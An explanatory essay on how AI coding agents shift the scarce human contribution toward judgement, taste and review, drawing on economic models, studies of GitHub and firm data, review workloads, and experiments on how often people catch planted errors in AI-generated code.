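# What employers still pay for when anyone can prompt a language model: judgement, taste and review of AI-generated work

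## What has become cheap, and what judgement, taste and review mean

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and can respond in writing to requests made in ordinary language. People type requests to chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to draft letters, summarise documents and write short programs. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little supervision. An engineer can give one a fault in a payment system and expect it to search the code, make a change, run the tests and report back. In late 2026 the best agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

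Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year before (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Use of AI at work was much narrower, at least in late 2025, when 21% of US workers in a Pew Research Center survey reported that AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier (cited in Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*).

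AI generation has gone furthest in software. On 22 April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. The share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai described engineers as now supervising teams of agents. The work of approving changes may be a large part of what employers still pay engineers for.

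### How a piece of work reaches its users

Suppose a dental practice loses money because patients forget their appointments, and it wants to text them reminders. Somebody first writes a specification, which describes what the software has to do: send a text the day before, let the patient cancel by replying, and send nothing to people who have opted out. A programmer or an agent then writes the code and submits a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that others can examine before it goes in. Automated tests, small programs that run the new code and compare its results with the expected ones, usually start at this point. A colleague reviews the change and approves it or sends it back. Once approved, the change joins the shared code (the merge), and some time later the team starts using the new version with patients (the release). If the release goes badly, the team can roll it back,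 restoring the previous version.

With agents, writing code takes little effort. Agents help with the other steps too, but somebody who knows the practice still has to say what it needs. Researchers have found that the amount of code written has grown much faster than the amount of software released.

Reports and advertisements go through much the same stages under other names.

| Stage | Software | Consulting report | Advertisement |
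|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Specification | Client's question, scope and deadline | Brief: audience, message, budget |
| Making | Code | Analysis and draft | Words and pictures, often in several versions |
| Submission | Pull request | Draft goes to the partner in charge | Versions go to the creative director |
| Examination | Tests, then review by colleagues | Partner reads it, an analyst rechecks the figures | Creative director, lawyer and client look at it |
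| Acceptance | Merge | Partner signs it off | Client approves one version |
| Reaching people | Release | Delivery to the client | Publication or broadcast |

Software is easier to check because programs can do much of the checking in seconds. No such test can show that a market forecast is sensible, and once a client has acted on a report, the firm cannot undo that by withdrawing it. Advertisers learn something from sales, but only late, and many other things affect sales too. The ordinary work of software teams also leaves a dated record of every pull request, review and merge, which is a large part of why researchers know so much more about code than about memos.

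### Judgement, taste, verification and review

People use these words loosely, and often for each other. The dental reminders are enough to pull them apart.

Judgement means deciding what is worth making, what counts as success and which trade-offs to accept. The practice manager uses judgement when they aim for fewer missed appointments rather than more bookings, and when they accept that a few patients will dislike the texts.

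Verification means checking that a piece of work is correct and meets the request. For a program that texts appointment reminders, this includes checking that a patient with an appointment at nine on Monday gets the text on Sunday, and that someone who opted out gets nothing. These questions have right answers that a person or a program can find.

Taste is the ability to tell better work from merely acceptable work when no test or answer key settles the matter. Suppose an AI agent drafts two appointment reminders. One gives the time and how to cancel in a dozen words, and the other takes forty words to say the same, with a cheerful greeting and two exclamation marks. Both pass every check, but someone still has to recognise that the short one is better for a patient reading it on a bus.

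In a review, a person or a program examines finished work before anyone accepts it. Review uses verification and taste. The engineer who opens the pull request tries the opt-out case and reads the message. The engineer may also notice that the agent wrote new date-handling code although the team already had some. The new code works today but will annoy whoever has to maintain it.

Even if all of this goes well, the feature can still be a mistake. Perhaps most of the missed appointments were booked six months ahead by patients who needed a week's notice to rearrange their day. The practice would then have built the wrong thing, despite correct code, good wording and careful review. That is a failure of judgement, and a reviewer who looks only at the pull request will not find it.

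In *Earning taste and judgment*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) describes taste as compressed experience, a kind of pattern-matching that people earn through thousands of repetitions of routine code and bug fixes and that owes little to talent. In the essay, the AI agent investigates, implements, tests and reports, while the human decides whether the result deserves attention, verifies it, approves or blocks it, and is answerable for the consequences. Being answerable differs a little from the four terms above because it is a position rather than a skill, but employers may well be paying for it too. The essay is one practitioner's account and contains no measurements, though its division of labour matches what Pichai described at Google.

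### Why cheap prediction might make judgement dearer

The usual argument that judgement will gain value comes from three economists at the University of Toronto, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019). *Artificial Intelligence* treats machine learning as a technology of prediction, meaning the use of existing data to fill in missing information. The economists count drafting an email reply as a prediction problem, and on the same view a language model's report or program is a prediction of what a competent person would have written. A prediction has value only when someone uses it to make a decision, which also requires, among other things, judgement about how good or bad each outcome would be. When the price of prediction falls, people use more of it and want more of what goes with it, including judgement.

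Whether a worker gains from AI depends on which part of a task the worker does. Google's Smart Reply, which suggests answers to emails, does all the drafting for an executive assistant whose boss decides what to send. A loan clerk who both drafts replies and decides what goes out saves the typing and keeps the decision. A brain surgeon gains from a probe that predicts whether tissue is cancerous, while a human-resources worker whose main skill is guessing from résumés who will do well may find that skill worth less. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb declined to forecast the net effect on jobs and called it an empirical question. A year earlier, they had argued in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* that prediction and judgement are complements (each makes the other more valuable) only as long as judgement is not too difficult.

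Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, then split judgement in two. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something could be better. In their simplest model a worker improves a product round by round. In each round the worker spots a possible improvement with probability γ, every improvement is worth M after costs, and the work stops the first time the worker spots nothing. The expected value of the whole job is

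V = γM / (1 − γ).

A worker with γ = 0.5 can expect to find one improvement before running out of ideas, and a worker with γ = 0.9 can expect to find nine. Suppose a tool makes each improvement easier to carry out, so that M rises from 1 to 1.5. The first worker gains 0.5 and the second gains 4.5. In this model, a better tool always makes opportunity judgement more valuable.

Payoff judgement, knowing which action to take once one knows how things stand, becomes more valuable only while the combined result of person and tool improves. The economists' example is a doctor who has a diagnosis and must choose a treatment. Suppose the right treatment is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth −50. If diagnoses are right 70% of the time, knowing which treatment goes with which diagnosis is worth 55 per patient on average, and at 90% it is worth 85. But people try less hard when a tool helps them.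 If the doctor eases off so far that doctor and tool together are right only 60% of the time, the same knowledge is worth 40. Skill at carrying out the work loses the most value, because the tool replaces it. In the model, inequality between workers can therefore fall at first, as the tool removes the advantage of that skill, and rise later as differences in judgement matter more.

This is theory, and its simple version assumes that the tool does not change γ. That assumption is weak in 2026, because a chat model will propose improvements when asked. If it raises the weaker worker's γ from 0.5 to 0.8 and leaves the stronger worker's unchanged, the stronger worker's advantage shrinks from nine to one to a little over two to one. The economists acknowledge that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgement. Other work, such as *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), considers the case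 where machines do the judging too.

### Setting goals and being able to evaluate output

For the economists, "judgement" means wanting the right things, but managers who say they need people with judgement often mean people who can tell whether the machine's work is any good. Margondai and colleagues call the specifying of goals and payoffs "preference-setting" and the skill of evaluating output "verification competence". The practice manager may know exactly what the reminders are for but be unable to tell whether the code exposes patients' phone numbers. An engineer might spot the leak in a minute without knowing whether the reminders are worth sending.

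The distinction matters to employers because relying on AI probably affects the two abilities differently. Margondai and colleagues see no obvious reason why handing work to a machine should weaken someone's sense of what they want, but they expect the ability to check work to fade without practice. Their best field evidence comes from medicine. After clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. Critics have pointed out that the patients before and after differed and that the study covered only nineteen doctors, so the fading is a reasonable worry but not an established fact.

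Educators have arrived at a similar split. *Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026) divides work with generative AI into framing the task, judging the output, and steering the model with corrections, and its tests with automatic graders suggest that the three can be scored separately. Human raters have yet to confirm that. (What it calls judging is mostly verification in the sense above, and framing is closer to judgement, which shows how easily readers of this literature can talk past each other.)

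*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that a person who can judge one agent's work may not have time to judge the work of a hundred. If a pull request takes twenty minutes to review, reviewing one from each of a hundred agents takes more than thirty-three hours. An employer in that position may lack people who can evaluate the work, or may have them but not enough of their time, and the two problems have different remedies.

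### What would show that employers pay for any of this

Pay is the most direct evidence of what employers value, since an employer who pays more for an ability gives something up to get it. But pay changes slowly, and the data are noisy. Humlum and Vestergaard, whose study Margondai and colleagues review, followed 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of eleven exposed occupations two years after adoption. This is hard to reconcile with any claim that the market had already changed what it pays for judgement by then, though the study covers early tools and offers little evidence about agents.

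Hiring changes faster than pay. Firms that take on more experienced people and fewer beginners may be paying for the ability to evaluate work, or they may be reacting to interest rates and overhiring after 2021. Interviews show more directly what a firm is looking for, because redesigning them takes staff time and changes who gets hired. Google is piloting a round in which candidates read, debug and improve existing code with Gemini's help while interviewers assess, among other things, "output validation", according to Exponent's *Google's AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026). Meta scores verification as one of four criteria in its own version. This is decent evidence that both companies want the skill, but it doesn't show what they pay for it. Performance ratings would help more if they affect raises and the researcher can see the ratings themselves, since a line about judgement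 on an appraisal form may have no effect on anyone's rating.

Statements by managers are the weakest evidence, because they are easy to make and the speaker often sells the product. Even honest impressions can be wrong. In a trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sixteen experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A follow-up in February 2026 found tentative signs that newer tools do speed developers up, but people can still misjudge the effect.

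Google's 75% figure calls for the same caution. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) sets it beside two surveys. Developers surveyed by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. In a survey for New Relic, another software company, 67% of 200 technology managers put the share in their own organisations between 51% and 75%. The surveys asked different people about different things, so the gap does not show that managers exaggerate. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* (2026) reports that some Google staff were mocking the tools. In May 2026 one of them posted a doctored slide from the company's annual conference that read "I/O announces entirely new ways to slop". The joke does not measure how much code AI writes, but it suggests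 that the people approving the work would have described it differently.

By October Pichai was himself playing down the share of code written by AI, and said that Google now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) reports from a podcast interview that he looks at, among other things, how often teams have to roll code back. He said in that interview that the rate had dropped by about a third within four weeks of the release of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new flagship model (龙, *谷歌CEO最新访谈*). Rollbacks can be counted, so their rate is a better measure than the share of code written by AI, but this figure comes from the head of the company that sells the model.

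## Finding the step that limits the work

The human contribution that has become scarce varies by job. In a team that makes appointment software for dentists, it may be code reviewers' time or the knowledge of the one person who understands how a practice books its patients. A manager can often tell which by seeing where unfinished work piles up.

A weak link is the step in a chain of work whose capacity limits the output of the whole chain. If the dental team can write forty changes a week, review fifteen and release thirty, it will release only fifteen. If agents raise the writing to eighty, the team still releases fifteen and the queue for review grows faster, whereas a second reviewer would double the releases. In practice the limit is less strict. Code with good tests and a clear description is quicker to review, so better tools for writing code help a little even when review is the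 weak link. Researchers have tried to measure how much they help.

### From lines of code to finished releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub keeps a dated public record of every commit (a saved set of changes), pull request and release in its public projects. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also gave the economists confidential records of who had used its Copilot coding tools and when.

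They compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which became widely available in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents such as Claude Code edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, work on a task independently, then submit a pull request.

Comparing users with non-users is tricky, because developers tend to pick up a new tool when they are about to be busy. The economists therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request at the same time of year, had made a similar number of commits over the preceding eleven weeks, and never visibly adopted any of the tools. They took this twin from one year earlier, since by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI in private. They then measured each person's weekly output against that person's own earlier average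 and tracked the gap between the twins for thirty weeks, a design known as a matched event study. (Agents' own commits have no counterpart in the earlier year, so for those the economists simply compared before and after.)

The percentages below are for weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimenting. The last column is for Docker, a non-AI tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run.

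| Rise in weekly output, % | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,630 | 183 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 | 68 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 180 | 23 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 150 | 22 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 50 | 4 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | no estimate | 30 | 12 |

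Commits rise 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents are added and 180% with autonomous agents as well. The number of projects rises 50% and the number of releases 30%. These cumulative figures are sums of separate estimates (36%, 109% and 34% for commits), and the autocomplete users of 2022 were mostly not the agent users of 2025, so the figures don't describe one group of developers adopting all three tools. Autonomous agents add nothing to the release total because they cannot publish releases themselves, which may make the gap between commits and releases look slightly wider than it is.

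The table includes Docker as a placebo test. If people tend to take up new tools when they are entering a busy spell, their output should rise after adopting Docker too. Their commits did rise, by 23% in the long run. The other placebo was GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, whose buyers had a short spike in activity and then no detectable gain. Docker probably does make teams somewhat more productive, so the economists treat 23% as the most that busy spells could explain. Subtracting all of it from the 109% gain for interactive agents leaves 86%.

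Autocomplete does worse in this comparison, because its numbers are much like Docker's and shrink in a similar way from lines to releases. For releases, even the interactive agents' 20% is hard to distinguish from Docker's 12%, because the margins of error overlap. The economists also had to leave out anyone who had published nothing in the eleven weeks before adoption, which was most of the sample. The evidence that agents increase coding much more than Docker does is strong, but it is thin for releases.

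The figures are averages of each person's percentage change, so they can overstate the rise in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The least active developers gained most. Among the tenth who had been most active on each measure, interactive agents raised commits by 12% and pull requests by 9%, but did not increase releases. Full-time professionals are probably closer to that group than the average GitHub user is.

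All of this evidence comes from public projects, but most commercial code is private. In November 2025 the economists' method picked up only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, because the rest used it only in private projects. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers much of that gap with data on 700,000 workers at 718 firms from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. It compares firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted late or never. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose 30% and pull requests 23%. Finished work, measured by the tasks and whole projects that teams closed in their tracking software, rose too little to distinguish from zero, and the estimates rule out a gain above 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

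The company figures are smaller partly because they cover everyone at a firm, including people who never used the tools. But the two data sets have different weaknesses, and in both the gain is smaller for finished work than for the steps leading up to it.

### The weak link as a formula

Economists write the idea as a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Let M be the amount of machine-made work, H the human capacity to check it, fit it together and decide what to do with it, and a the weight on the machine's part. Output is then

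Y = [a·M^ρ + (1 − a)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. When σ is above 1, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of review. When it is below 1, output depends on having enough of both. As σ approaches zero, output approaches the smaller of M and H. The dental team that writes eighty changes and releases fifteen is an example of this strict case. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which is close to it.

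A small example shows what that number implies. The equal weights in it are an illustration, and the paper's own calibration differs. Set M and H to 1 at the start, so that output is 1 as well. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3, and

Y = [½·M⁻³ + ½·H⁻³]^(−1/3).

If machine output rises 2.8-fold, as commits did in the study, M⁻³ falls to 0.046, the bracket comes to 0.523, and Y is 1.24.

| Machine output | Human capacity | Total output |
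|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.241 |
| 5.6 | 1 | 1.258 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.260 |
| 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.359 |

Increasing machine work 2.8-fold raises total output by about 24%, and unlimited machine work would raise it by only 26%. From the 2.8-fold point, doubling machine work again adds about 1%, while 10% more human capacity adds about 9.5%. At the start, an extra hour of human or machine work added the same amount of output. After the 2.8-fold increase, an extra human hour adds about 2.4 times as much as it did at the start, although the person is no better at the work. This is the economic reason to pay more for the human part, but it holds only while the extra output sells for about the same price as the old output.

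The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With equal weights, unlimited machine work adds 26% when σ is 0.25, doubles output when σ is 0.5 and multiplies it by eight when σ is 0.75. From 1 upwards there is no ceiling at all. (At 0.5 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, the programmer's rule for how much a whole program gains when one part of it runs faster. A blog commentary that shares the paper's title, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), explains the model in those terms.)

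The formula also assumes that people don't change what they do. A developer who no longer types code can spend some of the time saved on reviewing, which raises H in the formula. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this but hold human effort fixed because the full problem has no neat solution. The 26% is therefore the ceiling for a firm that buys the tools and leaves everyone's job unchanged.

For their own calibration, the economists treat the six rows of the GitHub table as six layers. Each layer combines work from the layer below, given a weight of 0.75, with new human effort. They fitted the weight and the elasticity to the autocomplete column alone, because autocomplete helps only with typing. Given 228% more lines of code, the fitted formula predicts gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% for the five rows below, compared with measured gains of 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. The fit is decent,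 though it rests on five numbers from one tool, and the same two values come fairly close to Docker's column as well. If Docker really raises output, that supports the idea that software work is layered in this way. But people may merely adopt Docker when they start something new, in which case the same habit could have produced part of the autocomplete pattern. The economists call the exercise suggestive.

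In this calibration, unlimited code at the bottom layer would raise releases by only 9.5%, but interactive agents raised them by 20%. Taken at face value, this means the agents must also help with later steps, because a tool that only writes code could not raise releases that much. The middle rows support the same conclusion and are less noisy. Interactive agents increased files, commits and pull requests far more than the formula predicts, and autonomous agents, which open pull requests themselves, increased pull requests about twice as much as commits.

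The step that limits the work changes, as Demirer and colleagues expect, and the gap between code written and software shipped may narrow. The developers they studied had adopted these tools by December 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. A manager in late 2026 cannot assume that the step that was short of people in 2025 still is.

### More apps, but no more use

After a release, somebody still has to want the software. The economists counted new apps in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store (for browser extensions) and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. New apps on Google Play fell for a long time to 42,000 a month, then recovered modestly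 to about 60,000. SourceForge showed no acceleration.

Usage did not rise with the number of new apps. The economists added up the downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, using ratings for Apple because it does not publish downloads. The total stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new apps with almost no audience also went up, which makes it less likely that small niche apps were serving their few users better than the old ones did. On Apple's store, 86% of new apps now fail to reach ten ratings in three months, up from 79%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

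Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations and say their data cannot distinguish between them. The additional apps may be worse, because developers still have to test, polish and adjust a product until people want it, and AI has made only the code easier to produce. Or the apps may be as good as before but compete for a fixed amount of attention, since search rankings and word of mouth do not expand when more apps arrive.

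If quality is the problem, an employer should spend money on people who can tell a good product from a passable one and keep working on it. If the problem is getting people's attention, better reviewers would only add to the apps that nobody opens, and the firm needs someone who can reach customers or who will decide not to build the app.

The evidence has limits, most of which the economists state. They have barely a year of data since agents became common, and people take time to find new apps. Some of the new apps may exist to serve demand for AI itself. The study measures quality only indirectly, through downloads and ratings, which are also poor measures of how much people value a free app. The app stores leave out software that companies build for their own staff or sell to other businesses. The flat usage therefore has little bearing on a team that sells to two hundred dental practices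 under contract and doesn't compete for search rankings. The economists also warn that their numbers may not carry over to other fields, because software is the most advanced use of generative AI so far.

### Measuring where work waits

Press coverage, such as Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026), has tended to identify review as the new limit. Chen and Stratton's data support that for the average firm, but for a particular team it is a guess. *AI tooling may have solved coding, but not solutions delivery*, an essay by the software consultancy Test Double, borrows from the Theory of Constraints, a school of management from the 1980s. It advises firms to measure their own end-to-end flow before they name the constraint or buy tools to fix it. Consultants have an interest in recommending measurement, but the advice is sound and measuring is inexpensive.

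The manager lists the steps that a piece of work goes through and records, for each step, how many pieces arrive in a week, how many the team can finish, how many are waiting and how long one piece takes once somebody picks it up. A software team can get most of this from the dates on its requests, pull requests and releases. These are invented figures for the dental team:

| Step | Arrive per week | Team can finish per week | Waiting on Friday | Typical wait |
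|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide and specify | 20 | 25 | 4 | 1 day |
| Write code (agents) | 20 | 100 | 0 | none |
| Review | 20 | 14 | 30 | 11 working days |
| Try out at one practice, then release | 14 | 16 | 3 | 1 day |

Changes are waiting for review, so any extra time should go there first. If a review takes forty minutes, another eighty minutes a week gets two more changes through and lifts releases from 14 to 16. Reviewing all twenty would take four extra hours, but the last two hours and forty minutes would not increase releases yet, because the person who runs the trials can handle only sixteen. The other four changes would wait for trials instead. It is therefore better to add capacity in small amounts and measure again after a few weeks, especially before hiring anyone. Alfonso Graziano of the software developer Nearform likewise told LeadDev, a trade publication, that AI can shift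 where work gets stuck.

The team could also send less work to review. If the practices would never miss six of the twenty requests, whoever decides what to build can turn those down, and the queue stops growing without any more time spent on review. This remedy depends entirely on judgement and is probably the cheapest in the table.

Queues can mislead because some shortages don't produce one. Reviewers under pressure may approve changes without reading them, which keeps the queue short but leads to faults and rollbacks later. Quick approval of a long change is a warning sign. If agents are idle because nobody has worked out what to ask for next, the team is short of judgement, even though no work is waiting. If reviewers keep sending work back because it solves the wrong problem, the fault is in the specification, and more reviewers won't help much. If the team releases everything promptly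 and customers ignore it, the limit may be demand or the choice of what to build.

A long queue also doesn't show whether the team lacks time or skill. One way to find out is to clear a reviewer's calendar for two mornings. If the queue shrinks and the faults don't increase, the team was short of time, and it can move meetings or share out the reviewing. If the reviewer still cannot tell whether a change to how the software stores patients' phone numbers is safe, the team needs somebody who can, which will cost more than freeing up a morning.

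In an interview with Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer advises managers to look at where people spend too much of their time, make teams smaller, and move people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. The first and last suggestions follow from the data. Making teams smaller is riskier. Smaller teams need less coordination, but a firm that removes an experienced reviewer may reduce its capacity at the step that limits the work.

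Most offices have no such record of dates. A consulting partner can make one for the last ten reports sent to clients by writing down when the request came in, when the first draft was ready, when the partner opened it, how often it went back for revision and when the client received the report. If drafts that used to take a fortnight now take two days but then sit unread for nine, the partner's reading time is limiting the work, and a faster drafting tool will not get reports to clients any sooner.

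## Reviewing AI-generated code and documents

A team with a growing review queue can find more reviewers or review less. One software company did some of both after its managers asked for twice the output. Researchers have its records from before and after.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software firm emailed the engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests per head within twelve months with the help of AI. The firm paid for two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and did not limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026.

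The firm reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Output barely changed at the announcement. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools, and rose further as that developer used them more. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. These differences may exist because productive people use the tools more.

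Like Demirer and colleagues, He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output after starting to use AI with that of a comparison group, in this case coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same month. By this method, AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling reached everybody at once in early 2026 and may have come from better AI models or from something unrelated to AI, so the true effect lies somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure depends on the method. A simple before-and-after model puts the average gain from adopting the tools at 42%, while two stricter models put it at about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

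Adoption raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for staff engineers (the grade above senior), but the differences between these grades were not statistically significant. Managers gained most, at 86%, probably because many of them had written little code before. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is statistically uncertain.

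The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers add that none of their checks measures what the extra code was worth. They also say the firm's gain is probably at the upper end of what others can expect, because the firm is so keen on AI and has unlimited budgets and many new projects.

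The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

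The firm saw no obvious damage. Reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) rose 1.4-fold per developer, but pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so the share that were reverts fell slightly. In the fortnight after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company decides which changes to label as AI-written and may favour safe ones. A fast-growing total also dilutes the share of reverts, and teams only revert faults they notice.

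The human review that disappeared may have mostly served purposes other than finding defects. Engineering Enablement, a newsletter from DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, cites an older Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments concerned defects. Reviewers also use comments to suggest alternatives and to teach each other how the system works. Another possibility is that faults are accumulating in code that nobody has read. The records stop in April 2026, too early to tell which explanation is right, but a few years of incident reports and maintenance costs would settle it.

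### How many hours review takes

If ten engineers each merge five changes a week and each change takes half an hour to review, the team needs 25 hours of review a week, or 2.5 hours per engineer. If the number of changes doubles, each change is 64% larger, and review time grows in proportion to size, each review takes about 49 minutes and the team needs 82 hours a week, or 8.2 per engineer.

The 64% growth in the median pull request is DX's figure, so it is vendor data. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), a paper on Meta's automated review system, reports that lines per change at the company rose 105.9% over a year and changes per developer rose 51%. Meta attributes more than 80% of the rise in changes to AI agents. The table applies each growth rate to the same team.

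| Growth since the start | Changes per engineer per week | Minutes per review | Review hours per engineer per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 30 | 2.5 |
| Twice the changes, same size | 10 | 30 | 5.0 |
| Twice the changes, 64% larger (DX's size figure) | 10 | 49 | 8.2 |
| Meta's growth in both | 7.6 | 62 | 7.8 |
| Growth at the firm that He and colleagues studied | 10.5 | 52 | 9.1 |

The assumption that review time scales with size is weak. Some long changes are repetitive and quick to read, and tired reviewers skim. If the engineers in the third row spend only five hours a week on review, each line gets about 60% of the attention it used to get. Teams also don't share reviewing equally. If only two of the ten engineers know the code well enough, each has to do 41 of the 82 hours.

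Code review takes authors' time as well as reviewers'. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites Google's finding that authors spend about 60 minutes of active work on an average change between sending it for review and submitting it. At that rate, an author who goes from five changes a week to ten would spend another five hours a week on this work.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in the summer of 2026. The median respondent reported spending six to ten hours a week on review. Of those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of review than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. Only 9% of the developers who received the survey answered it, and overloaded reviewers may have been more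 likely to reply, or less likely because they were too busy.

### How often people catch planted errors

Giving people those hours would not guarantee that they find the faults. In an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran with a 2023 model, consultants did worse with AI on a task beyond its abilities, a result that He and colleagues still cite. The model is long out of date, but users can still get a plausible answer with no signal that it is wrong, as those consultants did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the older term automation bias for the tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

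In the most detailed recent experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to do six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks, which participants had been told covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

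In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the required check, so laziness does not explain the misses. In 23 of those, the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, people tested for a specific risk, and 35 of these tests produced output that exposed the fault. Five people then looked at that output and did not see what it meant, and four more saw the fault but failed to fix it.

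In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example again would not necessarily reveal the fault, but testing a £50 charge followed by a £50 refund would, because the total should be zero. People who thought of a case like that usually caught the fault. They also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8 for those who missed it, and spent more of the time not typing.

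Beginners in Python caught 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The tasks were short and the faults varied widely in how often people caught them, from 8% for one to 75% for another, so 39% can't be treated as a general rate for professional review.

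Other experiments had similar results. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines in a program that state what must be true at that point. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the wrong ones, which is no better than chance, and were about equally confident in both cases. People were not much better at checking documents before AI. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 203 scientific peer reviewers in one trial found about a third of the ten major errors planted in a paper, and 522 reviewers in another found 2.6 of nine on average.

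What improves detection is less certain, and the obvious remedies do badly:

- **Explanations.** Kaufman and Murali found no overall benefit from explaining the assertions in plain language. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked AI answers with the help of a model's explanation accepted more of them and detected errors less well than people who had only the source document.
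- **A tidier account of what the agent did.** Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a clearer display of an agent's assumptions and steps. Twelve people found errors faster with it but were not noticeably more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before.
- **A warning label.** In the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time (2026)*, reviewers spent longer on code with a label that attributed it to a language model, but examined it no more thoroughly.
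- **Short training.** It helped the 522 peer reviewers only modestly.

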